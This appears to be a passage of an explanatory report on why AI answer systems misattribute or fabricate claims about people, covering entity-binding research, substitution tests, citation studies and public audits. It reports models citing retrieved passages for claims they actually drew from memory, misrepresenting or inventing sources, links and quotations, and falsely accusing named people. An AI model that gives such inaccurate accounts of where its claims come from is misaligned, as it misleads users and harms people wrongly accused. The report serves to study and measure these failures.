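Splitting the documents into five-sentence passages kept 86.3% of the pronoun-name pairs together, so about one pronoun in seven was separated from its name. A widely used splitter with its default settings kept 96.1% together, and the best method, which allowed passages of up to 1,100 tokens, kept 99.0%. The documents were legal, technical and social science texts. News stories about people use "he" and "she" far more, so separating even a small percentage of pairs could affect many sentences. The measure also counts a pair as intact when the passage mentions two men and "he" could refer to either.

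Using longer passages is therefore an easy fix, though each one is also likely to mention more people. Another fix, used by *CLAP* (2025), is to replace the pronouns in each passage with the names they stand for and keep the document's title alongside the text. In *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini do a similar rewrite and measured the effect on seven small models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, rose from 0.56 to 0.78. For Mistral-7B it rose only from 0.41 to 0.44, and on a set of yes-or-no questions no model gained more than 0.003. Search results barely improved either; the largest average gain was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

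None of these scores measures misattribution, and the rewrite can introduce it. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may interpret a reference differently from a human reader. If it replaces "he" with the name of a witness instead of the defendant, the source passage itself becomes wrong, and every later check against that passage will confirm the error. A system that rewrites passages should keep the original wording and check answers against it. When running the third test, a developer should restore names by hand from the full page.

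### Facts that the model attaches to the wrong person

If the passages are about the right people and contain all the names, but the answer still swaps the names, the fault may be in how the model keeps track of which details belong to which person. Researchers call this tracking *binding*.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short passages about two people, such as one that places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital, naming only the countries. They found that the model's internal representations carry a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID. Each representation is approximately a sum of two lists of numbers:

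Alice = numbers for the name + tag 1

France = numbers for the country + tag 1

Bob and Thailand both get tag 2, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country with the same tag. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the two countries' tags inside a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second, as expected if each person now had the other's country. Swapping the people's tags as well brought accuracy back to 97% and 99%. Adding random numbers instead of swapping tags had almost no effect.

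Those passages mentioned two people. A court report may mention a dozen, and Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that longer lists are harder. Earlier work had suggested that models look up a fact mainly by its position, for example as belonging to the second person mentioned. In lists of 20 groups, this position signal was precise at the beginning and end but imprecise in the middle, where it often pointed to a neighbouring group. The models compensated with two other signals, one that goes from a name to the item bound to it and one that points directly at the answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread the list out with 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal almost vanished from the first half, except for the first group.

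The pattern held across nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. The experiments altered the models' internal signals, so they show how a mix-up could happen but not how often it does. They also suggest another test for a false claim about, for example, the seventh of twelve defendants. If the error stops when the developer moves that defendant to the top of the passage or deletes the neighbouring defendants, poor binding is a likely cause.

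A model can also hold the right pairing and still give the wrong answer. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 open models lists of eight invented pairs followed by meaningless text, then asked about one pair. They trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's internal activity. The classifier found the right pairing for a median of 29% of the questions that the model got wrong, and for 65% in one model. Picking one of the eight at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

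Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the model's internal state towards the pairing the classifier had found. This raised accuracy on all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, but it also made some correct answers wrong. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial system don't have, and the best of the 16 models already answered 97.9% of these simple questions correctly.

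A more practical fix is to give the model text about fewer people at once. When Pham and colleagues tested models on namesakes, the models did better with one passage at a time than with all the passages together. A system could extract the facts about each person separately and combine them only at the end, though this would take more calls to the model.

### Answers that come from memory

In the fourth test, *counterfactual substitution*, the developer changes a fact in the sources. Abbas and colleagues used it in 2026 to measure how often a cited statement comes from the model's training. They picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a year, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the new answer gave the false number, the model had taken it from the passages, and if it gave the original number, the model had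 supplied it from memory. They discarded answers that gave neither number, generally those that gave both, and any case in which the question contained the original number.

For example, they changed the release year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in every passage. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages.

| Model | Claims decided | From memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
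| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

The four largest models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell the two kinds of claim apart by checking whether there is a link.

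The shares depend on how far the false year is from the true one. The table uses shifts of 18 to 40 years. With shifts of two to five years, the share fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, and with shifts of more than a century it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. It is sensible for a model to reject an absurd date, so the smaller shifts are the fairer test. Qwen2.5-14B sometimes reported the planted date and added that it looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted those answers as coming from the passages.

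A small oversight can also badly distort the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the year. Correcting this reduced the share for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

#### Why entailment checks missed these answers

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether entailment models could identify claims that came from the answering model's memory. Across four entailment models and six answering models, the AUROC averaged 0.53, barely better than guessing. On Qwen2.5-7B, a checker that read only the cited passage also scored 0.53.

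Their explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with what it has written. This fits ordinary use, where a true date from memory will usually match the page, but not this result, because the planted year had replaced the true one everywhere. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the stated value in 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages and, by design, in 0 of the 35 claims from memory. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, so the scores are stronger evidence that these entailment models miss a wrong year than that no support check could detect such answers.

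Methods that compare the model's confidence in the number with and without the passages did better, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Even so, at most 45% of the claims they flagged really came from memory. Let c be the cost of missing such a claim, measured in false alarms. Flagging is worthwhile only if:

share of flags that are correct > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a missed claim and a false alarm are equally bad, the share has to exceed 50%, and no model reached that. If a missed claim is five times as bad, about 17% is enough. An accusation against a named person might justify that weighting, since a false alarm only makes someone check a sound citation.

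#### What the test leaves open for claims about people

The method covers only claims that contain a suitable number, so it gives no rate for statements about who committed an offence, who reported it or who said something. It also traces only the number in a claim. If the answer says the architect was convicted in 2016, the planted year, then the year came from the trial report, but the test doesn't show why the model attached it to him.

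The shares may also be wrong for little-known people. For 220 of its claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages, and 13.2% of those claims came from memory according to the substitution test. The figure was 2.9% for the 205 claims where it couldn't produce the number. A model that learned nothing about a private individual has little to recall about them. The risk is greater when that person shares a name with a celebrity, because the model can recall details of the celebrity's life instead.

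Substitution could help settle cases like Martin Bernklau's, where it is unclear whether Copilot misread the court reports he wrote or had learned from them in training. Someone with access to the system could change the offence in every retrieved report and see whether the accusation against him changed too.

### Applying the substitution test to names

Three versions of this idea are useful for names. In each, the passages stay fixed apart from the change, because a new search for an altered name would return different pages.

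| Change to the passages | Question | If the answer changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helen Marsh" becomes "Ruth Calder" | Who reported the accountant Tobias Renwick? | An answer of "Ruth Calder" came from the passages | An answer of "Helen Marsh" came from memory |
| The accountant becomes "Gareth Pell" in his own pages | Does the architect Tobias Renwick have a criminal record? | If the conviction disappears, the shared name caused the merging | The model links the two men for another reason, or remembers the claim |
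| Marsh and the accountant exchange places | Who reported whom, Renwick or Marsh? | The model responds to the roles in the text | The model isn't following the roles in the text |

The third version works even though the question contains both names, because both names stay in the passages. It can also reveal a model that reads the roles but consistently reverses them, because that model's answer changes with the text but is wrong both times.

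Names are harder to replace than years. The developer has to change the name in headlines and captions, along with initials and surnames used alone, and choose a new name that fits the pronouns. The new name should be as ordinary as the original, for the same reason that a small shift in a year is fairer than a large one. With famous people, other details may still reveal who is meant. If a passage described "Ruth Calder" as the first woman to serve as British prime minister, many models would write "Margaret Thatcher", and that answer would draw on both the passage and the model's memory.

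### Citations chosen after the answer

A system can also take a fact from one place and cite another. This can follow from the system's design, as when the model writes its answer first and a separate search then looks for pages to attach to each sentence. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations can't reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Command R+, the model they tested, chooses its own citations, but it too writes a version without citations first.

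The earlier planted-phrase experiment by Wallat and colleagues also covered passages that the model had cited for something else in the same answer. The model gave these passages the citation in 55% of cases, almost as often as retrieved passages it had not cited. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. First, changing the relevant fact in the cited page should change the answer or how the model reaches it. Substitution checks this condition. Second, adding irrelevant pages should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

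van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see what triggers a citation. In one example, the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asks for the capital of Uganda. They copied internal activity between the run with this document and a run with an irrelevant one, then measured whether the model was more inclined to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

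Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore the citation or suppress it, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model had apparently marked the name as one that also appears in the document. Activity at the point where the model produces the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected, which suggests that the decision to cite runs partly in parallel with writing the answer.

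If this also holds for people, a model would cite a report about the accountant in an answer about the architect simply because the report contains his name. This extrapolates from one small model and single-sentence documents. Van Dort and Heuss corrected some errors by strengthening or weakening the components involved, which recovered over 90% of missing citations and removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions that need several documents, though, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

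Invented links are easier to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gave three commercial models a tool that tests whether a web address works. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool doesn't detect working links to pages about the wrong person.

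For genuine pages, a more promising repair is to have the model select quotations first and then write each sentence from one of them. Wallat and colleagues list such a method, by Slobodkin and colleagues, but don't test it in their experiment. A developer who adopts it can use substitution to check whether the answers now follow the quotations. Each quotation must also keep the details that identify its subject. "Convicted Tobias Renwick of fraud" is an exact quotation from the trial report, but a model given only those words can still write that the architect is a criminal.

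## Estimating how often each failure occurs

Estimating how often AI systems invent or misattribute claims about people requires a sample of ordinary answers, not just those that led to complaints. People check every claim in the sample, which gives two rates:

fabrication rate = fabricated claims ÷ all claims checked

misattribution rate = misattributed claims ÷ all claims checked

### Choosing the people and the questions

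The choice of names can change both rates considerably, so an auditor should sample four groups separately:

- famous people, who have many web pages and appear often in training data
- obscure people with distinctive names, whose few pages leave gaps that a model may fill
- people who share a name with someone else, including some whose namesake is famous or has a criminal record
- people who write or speak about others' misconduct, such as court reporters, lawyers and judges.

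Some people fit more than one group, so the auditor needs a rule for placing them before the audit starts.

An overall rate has to reflect how often users ask about each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the misattribution rates in the four groups are 1%, 3%, 10% and 6%, and that the groups account for 70%, 15%, 13% and 2% of the claims users see. The weighted rate is about 2.6%, whereas a simple average would be 5%. The auditor should publish the group rates too, because the rate for some people, such as court reporters, can be much higher than the overall rate.

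Obscure people are the hardest to include in the sample, since an outsider often can't tell whether a claim about them is true. Using volunteers is a good solution because they know the facts about themselves and have agreed to the searches, though they may be easier to find online than most people. People who have already complained about an AI answer should not be in the sample.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, used 30 questions from real audience searches, none meant to trick the assistants. Auditors of claims about people could similarly ask who each person is, what work they do and whether they have been in legal trouble, with and without an identifying detail. Leading questions, such as a name followed by "scam", need a separate rate because they probably produce more false accusations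 than neutral questions, though real users do ask them, as in the Munich case. Each question should start a new conversation.

### Saving the pages and labelling the claims

The auditor should save the answer, the date, the model version and every retrieved passage on the day of the search. Outsiders can usually save only the linked pages, and even those may be unavailable. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tried to download every page that ten AI models had cited, but succeeded for only 58.3% of the addresses. Forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block automated visitors, accounted for a disproportionate share of the failed downloads.

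A misattribution can look like a fabrication if the page it came from wasn't saved, so false claims that may come from an unsaved page belong in a separate category. Counting them all as fabrications and then all as misattributions gives a range for each rate.

Two people should label every claim independently, using the question and all the saved pages but not the checker's verdict. They first decide whether each claim is true, then classify the false ones with the test described earlier. A third person can settle disagreements, but the auditor should publish how often the first two agreed. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

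A refusal contains no claims to check, so it doesn't affect either rate. The auditor still has to report refusals, because otherwise a system that answers only easy questions will look more accurate than one that attempts every question. Refusals have become rare in news answers. The four assistants in the EBU study refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. A reply asking which Tobias Renwick the user means is not a refusal, and the auditor should count it separately. It also helps to report, for each kind of false claim, the share of all questions, including refused ones, that led to at least one.

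A claim that contains both errors, such as "The architect defrauded a hospital", counts as a fabrication under the earlier test, but the labellers should also mark it as mixed. If 6 of 40 fabrications are mixed and another 40 claims are only misattributed, readers can then see that 46 claims involved the wrong person.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Labelling every claim by hand is expensive, so a developer may want an automated checker to label most of them. In an example with invented numbers, an audit covers 1,000 claims about people, of which 40 are fabricated and 40 misattributed. The checker catches 85% of the fabrications and 45% of the misattributions, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims.

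| True status | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Misattributed | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Correct | 920 | 46 | 874 |
| Total | 1,000 | 98 | 902 |

Counting all 98 flags as errors gives a rate of 9.8%, but the true rate is 8%. If reviewers discard the 46 false alarms, 52 real errors remain, and 34 of them (65%) are fabrications. The developer might conclude that the system fabricates almost twice as often as it misattributes, although the two failures are equally common.

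To correct this, the developer divides each confirmed count by the checker's sensitivity to that kind of error, measured in a separate test:

fabrications = 34 ÷ 0.85 = 40

misattributions = 18 ÷ 0.45 = 40

The corrected numbers are still uncertain, because the audit covers only a sample of claims and the sensitivities are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that allows for both. Once reviewers have removed the false alarms, it simplifies to:

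standard error = √(a(1 − a) ÷ n + r² × s(1 − s) ÷ m) ÷ s

Here n is the number of claims in the audit, and a is the share of them that the checker flagged and reviewers confirmed as one kind of error. The checker's sensitivity to that kind is s, measured on m known errors, and r = a ÷ s is the corrected rate. Suppose the developer measured each sensitivity on 200 known errors. For misattributions:

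standard error = √(0.018 × 0.982 ÷ 1,000 + 0.04² × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.45 = 0.0099

The 95% confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 2.1% to 5.9% for misattributions and 2.7% to 5.3% for fabrications. The interval for misattributions is wider because the checker found fewer of them. With counts this small, it is safer to use the full version of the formula, which adds a few imaginary cases to each count.

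#### If nobody sorts the flags

Without human review of the flags, the developer can estimate only the total error rate:

error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) = (0.098 − 0.05) ÷ (0.65 − 0.05) = 8%

The sensitivity of 65% is the average for an equal mix of the two failures. If the developer had measured it on a test set in which nine in ten errors were fabrications, it would have been 81%, and the estimated error rate would have fallen to 6.3%. The estimate is also much less precise than when reviewers sort the flags. If the developer measured the checker on 400 errors and 400 correct claims, the interval runs from 3.5% to 12.5%, compared with 5.7% to 10.3% with reviewers. That improvement is worth the small amount of work needed to review 98 claims.

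Another option is to label a random sample of the claims that the checker didn't flag. In a sample of 200 of the 902, labellers should find about one fabrication and five misattributions. Five misattributions would imply about 23 among all 902, close to the true 22. The interval is wide, roughly 7 to 52, but this method doesn't rely on a sensitivity measured elsewhere.

#### When the correction misleads

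The formulas treat the 1,000 claims as independent, but an answer that confuses two people may contain several false claims. One remedy is to draw people at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the rates from all the claims about them. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

A sensitivity measured on one system may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarizes a checker's quality as:

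J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of correct claims that the checker accepts. J is 0 for a checker that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In the worked example, it is 0.80 for fabrications and 0.40 for misattributions. As J falls, the same small error in the measured sensitivity causes a larger error in the corrected rate.

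Fiedler used Mistral Large to grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, which is too close to 0 to rule out guessing. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models ranked the less accurate one first with high confidence. A developer should therefore measure sensitivity on answers from the system being audited, and again when the model changes.

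### Audits of systems in public use

#### News answers

In the 2025 EBU study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, and those that normally block AI systems lifted their blocks. A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers from late May and early June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant inaccuracy in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant had them in more than 24%.

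The 31% sourcing figure includes answers with no links at all, and the 20% accuracy figure includes outdated information, so neither measures misattribution or fabrication. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one answer named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. If an old article in the search results supported that claim, the error was neither a misattribution nor a fabrication.

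The results for quotations also combine misattribution and fabrication. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. ChatGPT misattributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited page named the right speaker. Perplexity apparently fabricated statements from a trade union and Birmingham City Council. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) has separate categories for invented quotations and wrong speakers, but the published totals do not use them.

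Many of the study's questions were about people, such as "What did Marine Le Pen do?", but these people were among the most famous in the world, and the study gives no overall rate for claims about them. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests that no follow-up study had appeared by then.

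#### Google's AI Overviews

The AI company Oumi analysed Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*, using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder, Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the Overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that about 91% of the 1,609 Gemini 3 Overviews that Oumi could assess answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The cited text supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in the Overviews.

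Oumi could compare the two versions on 158 questions. The share of Overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were correct and also contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The last two figures are shares of all 158 Overviews, although The Decoder describes them as shares of correct answers.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared each claim only with the text fragments that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the same page didn't count. It checked whether the answer to the question was true, but not whether the other claims in the Overview were. Oumi built the checker, which can label an unsupported claim an "embellishment" or a "lie", among other things, but the published results only distinguish supported from unsupported claims. People checked a small sample of the checker's verdicts, including those on 25 correct Overviews.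 Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what users search for. Oumi did not publish separate results for questions about people.

#### Citations in expert subjects

In a larger audit in 2026, Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, covering subjects such as medicine, law and programming, to ten models from five companies. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. It classified 30.6% as misrepresenting their source, with rates for individual models ranging from 12.3% to 44.9%. On a sample of 200 citations, its ratings agreed well with those of three human annotators.

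In most of the failures, the cited page did not contain the claim at all. Seo and colleagues call these claims "fabricated", but the label, like AttrScore's "extrapolatory", covers some misattributions and true statements with the wrong link as well as inventions. The audit therefore can't separate misattribution from fabrication, and it did not sample questions about people.

The failures also add up over a long answer. Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in only 13.1% of citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one misrepresentation.

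#### Invented links and legal research

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, published in April 2026, measures how often AI systems cite web addresses that probably never existed. It counts an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy. Across ten models and research agents, 3% to 13% of the addresses met this definition. The rate was 10.7% for agents that write long research reports and 4.8% for models with ordinary web search.

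This rate measures how often links are invented, which can differ from how often claims are invented because an answer can attach an invented link to a true statement or a working link to a false one. The test can also misclassify a deleted page as invented if the archive never saved it. This error is probably more likely for pages about private individuals than for pages about celebrities. The questions came from research and professional fields and were not based on a sample of people.

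In their 2024 study of legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues used labels that seem closer to the two failures but don't separate misattribution from fabrication. They called an answer misgrounded if it cited a source that didn't support its claim, and ungrounded if it gave no source for a key claim. An invented ruling with a link to a real case is therefore misgrounded, and a true statement without a link is ungrounded. The specialist tools gave incorrect or misgrounded answers to between 17% and 33% of the legal questions, though these rates are now only of historical interest.

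| Audit | Main result | Can the two failures be separated? | Did it sample people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Significant problems in 45% of answers | Only in individual examples | Some questions named very famous people |
| Oumi, 2026 (Webb) | Cited text supported 67% of claims | No | No separate results |
| Seo and colleagues, May 2026 | 30.6% of citations misrepresented the source | No | No |
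| Invented references, April 2026 | 3% to 13% of links probably invented | No, it tested only links | No |
| Magesh and colleagues, 2024 | 17% to 33% of answers incorrect or misgrounded | No, its labels describe citations | No |

### What the audits imply about people

These audits found both failures in widely used products, even in answers about heads of state, but they don't show how often either occurs in claims about people. The share of false claims could be higher or lower than the share of unsupported ones, because many unsupported claims are true, and a claim that merges two people can appear to be supported by a page about the wrong one.

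The misattribution rate is probably higher for people with common names than for the politicians in the EBU study. In the earlier experiments with namesakes, models often merged people even when the passages distinguished them. The fabrication rate for obscure people is harder to predict. Few web pages mention them, so a system has more gaps to fill, but it may also decline to answer when it finds little.

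Failure rates from one product are a poor guide to another's. Seo and colleagues attribute to differences between companies 88% of the variation in how faithfully models reported their sources. Oumi's two rounds show that a product's results can change substantially within months, and that correctness and support can move in opposite directions.

An audit of answers about people would also need to be large to usefully estimate how often the most harmful errors occur. If an auditor checks 300 independent answers and finds no false criminal accusations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions about people a day would produce about 10,000 answers containing false accusations.
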